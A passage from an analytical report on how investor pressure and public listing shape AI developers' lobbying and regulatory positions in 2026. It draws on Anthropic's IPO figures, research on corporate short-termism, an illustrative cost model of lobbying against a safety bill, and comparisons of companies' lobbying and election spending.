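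Private investors are in some ways easier for executives to deal with. There are few of them, they can ask for details that the company would never publish, and they can't all sell at once. But a private developer that spends more than it earns depends on its next funding round. If a listed company's share price falls after a bad quarter, the company can wait for a better quarter, whereas a private company that fails to raise money may have to cut its research or sell itself.

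### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic faced quarterly scrutiny before its shares were listed. In mid-October it disclosed preliminary revenue of $16.8 billion for July to September, 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Few companies have grown so fast, but investors had hoped for more. *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* (Peers) suggested that the company had waited too long to go public, because slower growth would probably limit its valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that the news had reduced the company's expected value by about 4%.

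The full figures followed on 2 November in an amended prospectus. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) compared them with the second quarter's.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
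| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and its $567 million operating loss looks worse than it was. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as attributing the loss to two items: $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

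A chief executive could reasonably conclude from this that investors compare each quarter with the previous one, however good that was. A developer that has already rented computers for a new model also has to pay for them whether or not the model launches, so a delay would reduce revenue while much of the cost remained.

Anthropic raised money despite the disappointing quarter. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reports that the company and its co-founders, who sold some of their own shares, took in $119.5 billion from the public offering and an accompanying private placement. The shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day.

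Selling shares may also have affected how Anthropic talks about risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wrote its prospectus to sound as normal as possible, playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one critic's interpretation, and lawyers have other reasons to write prospectuses cautiously. If he is right, investors were influencing Anthropic's public statements before they could buy its shares on the exchange.

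### Studies of short-termism

Short-termism means giving up long-run value to make near-term results look better. Researchers have looked for it by asking executives, comparing listed companies with private ones, and examining what happened when governments changed how often companies must report.

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Most said they would avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if it meant missing analysts' consensus earnings forecast for the quarter. Four in five would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, and 78% would sacrifice some economic value to keep profits smooth. The researchers had expected to hear about accounting adjustments and were surprised when finance chiefs instead admitted to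 changing what the business did, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business.

The executives' answer is more believable because they had little reason to invent something so unflattering. But they were describing what they would do, so the survey doesn't show how much value they gave up in practice. It also dates from late 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when adjusting the accounts had become unusually risky and cutting a project may have seemed safer.

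*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with similar private ones. The data on private companies covered around 300,000 sets of annual accounts from 2001 to 2011, according to *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, by Asker and Ljungqvist. Listed companies invested substantially less and responded less when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to news about profits. That pattern is the strongest part of the evidence, because a general difference between listed and private companies would not obviously produce it.

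The comparison assumes that private companies with a few owners face less short-term pressure. This is plausible for a family manufacturer but much less so for OpenAI, which has many outside investors and keeps returning to them for money. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021), a later study of American tax returns, also found the opposite result. Listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research and development, the kind of spending that matters most in AI.

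Studies of reporting frequency also disagree. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) examined American companies that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Because the companies switched at different times, the paper could compare those that had just begun reporting more often with those that had not. It found that investment fell markedly after the switch. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) studied Britain, which introduced a quarterly requirement in 2007 and dropped it in 2014. It found no significant effect on investment from either change, though more companies began to publish forecasts once the requirement came in.

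The British rules allowed brief descriptive updates in place of full accounts, which may be why they had so little effect. The American changes were more demanding, but they happened when investors had far fewer other sources of information. Neither study's setting closely resembles that of an AI developer in 2026. The research as a whole supports the claim that many executives will trim worthwhile spending to meet a target, but it is much less clear that this makes listed companies invest less overall.

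### Roe's objection and the AI boom

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that people blame short-termism for far too much. American spending on research and development has risen relative to the size of the economy, when it should have fallen if stock-market pressure were reducing long-term investment across the economy. Spending on buildings and equipment has weakened, but it has also weakened in rich countries where stock markets have less influence. Investors can put the money they receive from share buybacks into younger companies. They have also paid high prices for companies such as Amazon and Tesla long before they earned large profits.

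Roe also distinguishes short-termism from selfishness. If a factory pollutes a river and the neighbours suffer the harm, its owners profit from the pollution both this year and in thirty years, so making them more patient would not stop it. Likewise, an AI developer whose product endangers outsiders could have very patient shareholders who still want it to fight a safety rule. Patience would help only where the harm eventually affects the company too, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or harsher laws.

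The AI boom, with more than $600 billion of spending planned for 2026, is the most striking example for Roe's side. Anthropic alone has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Much of that spending can pay off only years from now, so investors who cared only about the next quarter would not have bought Anthropic's shares.

Even so, investors were uneasy about AI spending in 2026. In October, Meta's shares fell by 3% after it reported a very good quarter and raised its forecast for AI spending (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*). Alphabet's shares dipped and Microsoft's held steady. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to ignore such a fall, so the fall is better evidence of what shareholders wanted than of what Meta would do.

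A broader sell-off came the following month. On 20 November, Anthropic's second day as a listed company, its shares fell more than 10% before the market opened. The technology investor SoftBank fell 14.5% in Tokyo on its worst day in more than two years. Dina lists several worries behind the fall, including the chipmaker Nvidia's role in propping up the industry after the departure of its chief executive, and the chance that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would make data centres harder to approve. Most of these worries are about whether the spending will ever pay off, and a long-term investor could share them.

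Investors in AI will wait for profits, but they want regular evidence that revenue is growing. That demand matters more than their patience about profits to an executive deciding whether to delay a launch.

### The SEC's half-yearly option

Requiring fewer reports might help if quarterly reporting is part of the problem. On 5 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting listed companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of quarterly reports. Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* (2026) explains that a company would choose once a year by ticking a box and could not switch mid-year. A company that left the box blank would keep reporting quarterly. Companies that chose half-yearly reporting could still announce first- and third-quarter results.

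The proposal has met heavy opposition from the people it was meant to spare from short-term thinking. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two groups concerned with financial advice warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for clients. By August the SEC had received more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) by Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change. Organised campaigns can easily inflate such totals. The campaign also said that the SEC's chairman had attributed the letters to a misunderstanding and that the agency was expected to go ahead.

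In September, Persson (2026) warned in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* that giving companies more options could make the market less standardised. The SEC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December.

Letting companies report every six months instead of quarterly would probably make little difference to AI developers. In Britain, fewer than one company in ten had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015, and those that stopped did not invest noticeably more than the others. A large developer that reported only every six months would make investors suspicious, particularly if its rivals kept publishing quarterly results. Investors would still hear about its sales from other sources, as they did when OpenAI missed its internal targets.

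## How the expected cost of a rule turns into lobbying

A company that cared only about profit would treat a bill like any other investment decision. It would estimate what the law would cost and how far lobbying could change the bill's chance of passing:

value of lobbying = change in the chance of passage × present value of the rule's net cost to the company

Present value is what a stream of future costs is worth today. Net cost is what the company pays to comply, minus what it gains from the rule, such as a lower risk of disaster. Harm to outsiders, an externality, counts only if somebody makes the company pay for it.

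### An invented example

A bill would require outside testing and tighter security at an AI developer worth $200 billion. Complying would cost $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident by 0.1 percentage points. Such an accident would cost outsiders $5 trillion and wipe out the company.

Outsiders gain 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year, which is five times the rule's annual cost of $1 billion. But the company's shareholders can lose no more than their $200 billion, so the rule saves them only $0.2 billion a year and leaves them $0.8 billion a year worse off. At a 10% discount rate, that annual loss has a present value of $8 billion. Lowering the bill's chance of passing by two percentage points is therefore worth 2% of $8 billion, or $160 million, to shareholders.

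The executives of this company can agree with the bill's sponsors about every fact, including the size of the danger, and still make money for shareholders by fighting the bill. They may also fear losing more than $8 billion if investors respond to the law by lowering their growth forecasts.

A company worth $1 trillion would save $1 billion a year and break even. On these figures Anthropic, at its May valuation of $965 billion, would have fallen just short. In general, shareholders gain if the yearly cost of a rule is less than the fall in risk multiplied by the company's value. The $1 trillion break-even point assumes that the cost stays at $1 billion. If compliance always costs 0.5% of a company's value, no company is big enough to break even. Executives who think the tests would prevent few accidents will also expect smaller savings than the bill's sponsors do.

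| Company | Yearly saving from lower risk | Yearly net cost | Value of lowering the chance of passage by two points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worth $200 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $160 million |
| Worth $200 billion, but would survive the accident and pay nothing | None | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Worth $200 billion, with $800 billion of insurance priced by risk | $1 billion | None | None |
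| Worth $1 trillion | $1 billion | None | None |
| Worth $2 trillion | $2 billion | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $200 million |

The $2 trillion company would pay to help the bill pass if it needed the law to get the $1 billion gain. But it could get that gain by running the tests voluntarily, in which case the law would mostly affect its competitors.

### Liability, insurance and time

Making the $200 billion company liable for the whole $5 trillion would not change its decision, because the accident already costs it everything it has. Liability works better for accidents that a company could pay for. If the same $1 billion rule cut the yearly chance of a $60 billion accident by two percentage points, outsiders would gain $1.2 billion a year. A company that had to compensate its victims in full would save that amount and favour the rule, but if victims could recover only half, the company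 would save $0.6 billion and oppose the rule. *Production and externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively, causing harm through addiction and overdoses that far exceeds any legal liability.

Compulsory insurance can fill part of this gap. An insurer that charged by risk would lower the premium of a company that tested its models. With $800 billion of cover, the company would save $0.8 billion a year, enough to break even. With a flat premium, it would pay the same whether it tested or not. A policy that large is also far larger than those insurers normally sell.

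Investors' time horizon matters less than people usually argue. In the first example, the costs and savings arrive together every year, so a shorter horizon makes investors fight the bill less hard. If they looked only three years ahead, they would put the net cost at about $2 billion instead of $8 billion, and would pay $40 million for the two points rather than $160 million.

It has the opposite effect when the costs come first. If the $2 trillion company has to start testing now but its models won't be capable of causing the accident until the sixth year, the long-run savings are worth about $12.4 billion and the costs $10 billion, so patient shareholders would support the rule. Shareholders with a three-year horizon would oppose it because they would see about $2.5 billion in costs and no savings. The shareholders of the $200 billion company, which is in the same position as Roe's polluting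 factory, would oppose the rule however patient they were.

### How much stock it takes to oppose a rule

Shareholders are also members of the public, and a shareholder with a small enough stake should want the rule. In the model in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, small shareholders want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution than large ones do, because they give up less profit for the same reduction in pollution. A person who owns one Nth of the company, where N is the population, wants it to spend the amount that is best for society as a whole.

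In the example, if the $5 billion yearly benefit is spread evenly over 340 million Americans, each gains about $15 a year. A shareholder loses more than that once their stake exceeds about $3,700. Even someone with a modest stake therefore has a financial reason to oppose the rule, and a founder with billions of dollars in stock has a much stronger one. The model leaves out conscience and the risk that a founder dies in the accident. It also leaves out people's other investments, which matter to a fund that owns part of every company, because the fund also loses when one company harms the rest.

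### Opposing, delaying, weakening and supporting a bill

A company can also reduce a bill's cost by delaying it, which is often more realistic than killing it. If the law in the first example is certain to pass, a one-year delay reduces its present cost from $8 billion to about $7.3 billion. The saving of about $730 million is over four times the value of the two points. A company can get a delay through a later start date, a commission to study the problem or a lawsuit.

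Weakening a bill can mean two different things. One amendment might let the company run the same tests at half the cost, which would be worth $5 billion to the company without putting the public in more danger. Another might halve the number of tests, and with it the protection they provide. The company would gain $4 billion, and outsiders would lose $2.5 billion every year. A lobbyist can describe either amendment as making the bill workable. American lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but don't have to state which side it took, so they don't help distinguish the two.

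Support can be just as ambiguous. A company that sees a 30% chance of a strict law with a net cost of $3 billion a year expects to lose $0.9 billion a year. It should prefer a milder law that costs $0.8 billion a year for certain, provided the milder law rules out the strict one. Publicly supporting a goal costs even less. *Does Corporate Lobbying Benefit Society?* gives the example of a coalition of hundreds of large companies, whose co-founders include Amazon and Verizon, that urges the US government to set ambitious climate goals.

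### When a rule makes investors richer

A rule can raise a company's profits by burdening its rivals more. An audit that costs every developer $200 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, and half the revenue of one with $400 million. If five of the smaller companies leave the market and the large one wins half of their combined $2 billion in sales, at a 30% profit margin, it earns an extra $300 million, which is $100 million more than it pays for the audit.

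Anthropic's position on exemptions for small developers is a way to test the accusation that it favours regulation in order to crush its competition. A company with this motive should oppose such exemptions, because they remove the advantage it would gain from regulation.

The best evidence on AI rules and competition comes from *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (Chen, Wang and Zhou, 2026), an event study of the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. An event study measures how far share prices moved around an announcement beyond what the wider market would explain. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI did better than others, especially if they had experience of complying with earlier rules. Differences in size or lobbying did not explain the advantage. Companies with this combination also went on to earn a larger share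 of their revenue in the EU where their peers were less established there. This is what one would expect if regulation favoured the companies best prepared for it. But the study compares companies with one another, so it doesn't show that the proposal was good for AI companies as a group, and in 2021 the proposal's requirements were still years away.

Investors can also gain when one standard replaces many. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, multinational companies often found it more efficient to apply its standards everywhere than to follow different privacy rules in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. If a developer would spend $1.2 billion a year complying with ten state laws and $1 billion complying with an equally strict federal law, replacing the state laws with the federal one would save it $200 million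 a year, which is worth $2 billion at the same discount rate. A company would gain even more from a weak federal law, and it can make the same efficiency argument for either.

A third benefit is trust. Customers can't easily check whether a model is safe, so a careful developer has trouble charging more for its care. A credible test required by law would let customers see which models are safer. This benefit is real in principle but very hard to quantify.

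Companies also value predictable rules because they can budget for them, whereas they can do little to prepare for an ad hoc order. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation agenda now called the administration's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. They complained after the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

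Some stock-market evidence fits this. Yanhui Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risks by type and measured how each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in coverage. Only the coverage classed as misinformation reliably predicted returns, and that coverage peaked mainly on news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shares that did relatively well on such news returned about half a percentage point more per month than shares that did badly, after adjusting for other known risks. After reading the articles behind the peaks, Shen interprets the news as a sign of clearer policy and thinks investors demand a higher return on shares that suffer when policy is unclear. But news of a new law can also mean stricter policy, so the study is weak evidence that investors welcome regulation.

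### How share prices have reacted to AI rules

The most direct test of whether investors think regulation threatens growth uses President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) ranked companies by how often managers and analysts used AI terms on conference calls. Over the ten days after the order, stocks in the fifth of companies that used these terms most trailed those in the fifth that used them least by 1.84%. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in eighty tries. The gap narrowed when Shen left out the largest companies, which suggests investors expected those companies to bear most of the burden. After the launch of ChatGPT, by contrast, the companies that used AI terms most had beaten the others by 1.49%.

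For a company worth $1 trillion, 1.84% is $18.4 billion. The order mainly required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, which costs far less. If the order caused the fall, investors were probably worried about the laws that might follow. But this is a single event, and a lot of other news reaches the market in ten days.

A ban has a much larger effect. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises research by Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues on Italy, which blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. They compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe and found that those more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. They studied companies that use AI rather than those that develop it, and a safety rule that leaves the product on sale should do far less damage.

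The market's reactions in 2026 were also large, but harder to interpret. Rappler's *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) describes a sharp fall in AI-linked shares in Asia on 14 September, after the heads of leading developers called for slower progress. In New York that day, Nvidia lost 3.3% and its rival AMD 4%, while the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). All four sell hardware, and a slowdown would reduce their orders. A developer would also lose sales but save money on chips, so suppliers may have a stronger financial reason than developers to oppose a slowdown.

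In early November, after voters backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The same midterm elections also decided who would control Congress, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the limits. Still, investors seem to take restrictions on AI seriously, including those unrelated to model safety.

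### What lobbying earns

A well-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a tax break. In 2004, Congress let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a maximum tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz used audited tax disclosures to compare what companies saved with what they had spent lobbying for the law. They found a return of more than $220 for every dollar spent. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

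This calculation attributes the entire saving to lobbying, which assumes the law had no chance of passing without it. If the companies' lobbying raised the chance of passage by only two percentage points, the expected return was about $4.40 per dollar, which is still excellent. Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether the 22,000% return is typical, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

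Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) tried to isolate the effect of lobbying on the same tax break in *Return on Political Investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*. Companies that expect to save the most also have the most reason to lobby, so they used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the spending from the reasons for it. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. At that rate, the developer in the first example could get its $160 million for about $5 million. Lobbying on an AI safety bill probably returns less per dollar, because such a bill attracts much more attention and organised opponents than a tax break, which gives a few companies a large and certain gain that most voters never notice.

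Surprisingly few companies lobby, given returns like these. Benjamin Egerod writes in ProMarket that around 90% of listed American companies have never filed a lobbying report, which he attributes to a lack of information about what lobbying could do for them. Whatever the reason, answering to public shareholders is not enough to make a company lobby.

### Whether political spending serves shareholders

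The calculation assumes that companies spend money on politics to make shareholders richer, but several studies suggest that managers often do so to benefit themselves. Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang (2012), in *Corporate Political Donations*, examined American companies' federal donations from 1991 to 2004. An extra $10,000 in donations was associated with annual returns 0.074 percentage points lower than otherwise expected, and companies with worse governance gave more. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $7.4 million, which is too large for the extra donations to have caused. They are more likely a sign of managers who waste money in other ways too. Shapiro and Dowson (2012) object that the study covers only money given to parties and to political groups outside the campaign finance limits. It therefore shows little about lobbying on bills.

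Coates (2012), in *Corporate Politics, Governance, and Value Before and After Citizens United*, found a similar pattern among S&P 500 companies. In most industries, politically active companies gave their shareholders less power and were worth less. Some chief executives may have been thinking about their next job, since 11% of those in office in 2000 who had retired by 2011 went on to hold political positions. But in heavily regulated industries and those that depend on government, nearly every company was politically active, and this was unrelated to shareholder power or value. AI developers increasingly resemble this second group because they now sell to governments and need permits for data centres, so Coates's results don't support either view in their case.

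The clearest case of managers working against shareholders is lobbying over how companies are run. *Comments that Count* analyses letters that listed companies sent to the SEC about proposed governance rules. Most took management's side. When the SEC cited a company's letter and changed the final rule in management's favour, that company's shares fell. With a safety law, by contrast, managers paid in stock would lose money along with the shareholders, so they have little reason to depart from what shareholders want unless they care about something other than money.

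*Motivations for Corporate Political Activity* (2016) draws on more than 6.8 million observations of donations by chief executives and company committees, and concludes that business strategy and personal preference may both motivate this giving.

Investors influence companies' politics, though perhaps not in ways that increase profit. In *Investing in influence*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2025) found that after an investment firm buys a large stake in a company, the donations of the company's political action committee become more like the investor's own, by 31% on the measure they preferred in an earlier version of the paper. This also happens when the investor bought the stake because the company had joined a stock index, which makes it less likely that investors are just choosing companies whose politics they share. The effect is stronger when managers face contentious shareholder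 votes and may need the investor's support.

The same companies give less to the politicians who matter most to their business. This is a problem for the simple version of the argument about AI companies, because investors here appear to use their power over a company's political behaviour for their own political ends. But donations from these committees are small and legally capped, and investors may care much more about profit when a bill would cost the company billions.

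### Listed and private companies

Comparing how much similar listed and private companies lobby would better test whether the stock market drives lobbying, but such studies are hard to find. The data should exist, because private equity firms, which buy companies to resell them at a profit, must disclose their lobbying under the same rules as other businesses. The Good Lobby's *Is the rise of private equity making lobbying even more opaque?* describes these disclosure requirements.

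The closest substitute evidence concerns pollution, where companies can also profit from harming outsiders. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) used US greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016. After allowing for differences in industry, location and other characteristics, it found that independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. But private companies owned by private equity or similar investors did no better than listed ones.

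This suggests that the type of owner matters more than whether a company is publicly listed. OpenAI and, before its listing, Anthropic look more like the investor-backed companies than the independent ones. If the pattern holds for them, going public should change their behaviour less than taking outside investment did. Owners weren't assigned at random, though, and a family that keeps its company private may care more about its neighbours for reasons unrelated to investors.

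Shive and Forster also found lower emissions among listed companies in which mutual funds owned more of the shares. Pay may partly explain this. Chen and Wittry argue that owners rely more on performance pay when it is costly to watch managers closely, and Altiorem's *Production and externalities* summarises their finding that such pay can encourage production that harms outsiders. Stock pay at an AI developer creates the same incentive, whether or not the shares are listed.

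## What AI developers have done about regulation, compared by ownership

Ownership doesn't reliably predict which side an AI developer takes on regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations and were private for nearly all of 2026, but they took opposite sides in the biggest political fight over AI laws. OpenAI's president helped finance Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light rules and a single national standard overriding state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that wants stronger safeguards. Among the listed companies, Meta spends the most on lobbying, even though outside shareholders can't vote out its founder.

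### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report every quarter how much they spent. These are the reported totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| X | 0.7 | 0.2 |

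Most of the 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and most of the 2026 figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Amazon's figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Quartz (2026). Anthropic's 2025 total is the sum of four quarterly reports listed by Legilist, a lobbying database. The sources don't always agree. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet's 2025 total at only $13.1 million, perhaps because it leaves out some of the group's filings. X is the social network that Musk merged with xAI in 2025, and its figures don't include SpaceX's own lobbying.

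Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold the deciding votes, together spent $42.9 million on lobbying in 2025, while Amazon and Microsoft, whose boards outside shareholders could readily replace, together spent $28.0 million. If shareholder pressure drove lobbying, Amazon and Microsoft should have spent more, but this is only a rough test because the companies want different things from the federal government. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, Meta lobbied on children's online safety and chip exports as well as AI regulation, and Google lobbied on at least a dozen bills about AI and children's safety. Issue One, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, accuses Meta of trying to add legal immunity for the industry to a bill on children's safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the money these companies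 spent on lobbying about laws on advanced models.

Lobbying totals don't measure resistance to regulation either. Anthropic, which asks for more regulation, has outspent OpenAI, and its lobbying is growing faster. Anthropic's spending rose from $1.28 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, more than it spent in all of 2025. OpenAI's rose from about $1.2 million to $2.2 million. Meta's spending fell slightly, from $19.8 million in the first nine months of 2025 to about $19.0 million in the same months of 2026. The 2026 total includes $7.1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $5.9 million in the third, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

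OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent 23% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million. The Albanian news site 24 Orë puts it at nearly $6 million in *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), which fits the companies' second-quarter reports better. By then, at least 99 AI bills were before Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm from the technology.

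Some of this growth is the ordinary business of a company with more to sell, and a company that wants stricter rules for models can still want a great deal else from the same officials. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met White House officials and members of both houses of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Around the time it launched a health-care version of Claude, it also hired three new lobbying firms, one of which works mostly for health-care clients (Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026)). OpenAI has sought the White House's support for Stargate, its plan for a huge network of data centres.

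Nvidia's lobbying is an example of a company trying to remove one expensive rule. The federal government had barred it from selling its most advanced chips to China, which cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, or about a dollar for every $10,000 of sales at stake, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025 and lifted it in December. Huang's access to Trump may have mattered more than the lobbyists, and Trump may have had his own reasons, but the increase in spending is what one would expect from a company protecting its revenue.

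The AI developers' spending on lobbying is much harder to explain as a careful calculation of profit. Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying in the second quarter, about $170 for every $1 million of revenue. Executives who expected returns like those on the 2004 tax break would have spent many times more. The developers may expect much less from lobbying on AI bills, or they may not have built a large enough lobbying operation yet. Anthropic has lobbied the federal government only since March 2024, and OpenAI since November 2023.

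### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Federal pre-emption is the most useful issue for comparing the developers, because one federal law could override many state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A company that supports a broad override doesn't need to campaign against each state law.

Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, names Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those pushing for "blanket AI preemption", which it describes as a ban on state AI laws. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* independently lists Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of state regulation. These opponents argue that complying with a patchwork of laws would be difficult. The word "blanket" may overstate what some of the companies want, since a company that asks for a single federal standard could still accept serious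 safety duties under it.

Anthropic has opposed at least one version of federal pre-emption, the ten-year moratorium that Amodei criticised in a 2025 op-ed. The op-ed doesn't show that Anthropic would oppose every federal override. When the company announced its gift to Public First, it asked for "flexible regulation", which almost any developer could support.

In December 2025, Trump gave the companies that wanted pre-emption part of it by signing an executive order meant to limit state AI laws. Issue One reports that the order also empowered David Sacks, a White House adviser and technology investor, to organise a task force that would challenge those laws in court. A developer that wants a state law struck down therefore has less need to sue, and if the government brings the case, the developer avoids the legal fees and the embarrassment of attacking a safety law under its own name. As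 a result, counting only the lawsuits that developers file themselves would understate how much they benefit from litigation against state laws.

### Government access to models before release

In 2026, Trump signed another order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to review new models before their public release. Quartz describes the review as voluntary and quotes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, who called the order insufficient and accused the administration of creating a "wild west environment for AI development".

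The voluntary scheme is a poor test of how ownership affects behaviour. A company under heavy pressure to launch quickly would normally have more reason to refuse, but the government made refusal risky. It lifted June's export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models only after the company had added more safeguards, according to a video summary published with *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

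Both companies gave up some sales, at least for a while, and neither had listed shares at the time. Their cooperation is not good evidence that ownership mattered, because any developer facing an export ban has a strong commercial reason to cooperate. A fairer test would need a period when developers could refuse a review without penalty.

### Company money and personal money in the 2026 elections

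Election spending provides clearer evidence than the lobbying reports, because super PACs disclose which candidates they support. The source of the money matters, because the usual argument is about executives who use a company's money to protect its shareholders. An executive who gives his own money is closer to Friedman's proprietor.

| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Recipient or purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
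| Meta | Company | $65 million set aside | Electing state officials friendly to AI |
| Anthropic | Company | $20 million | Public First, which wants stronger AI rules |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Personal | $25 million each | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Personal | $25 million | President Trump's political action committee |
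| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Personal | $1 million | A super PAC in the Public First network |

The Brockmans are also among the largest donors to Leading the Future, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). It is less clear whether OpenAI's own funds went into the campaign. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several wealthy individuals together gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, but that total combines company and personal money.

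Meta's $65 million in election money is about two and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and Anthropic's $20 million is more than six times what it spent on federal lobbying that year. Lobbying reports therefore omit most of both companies' political spending. Meta aimed its election money at state officials, who write many of the AI laws that a federal override would displace.

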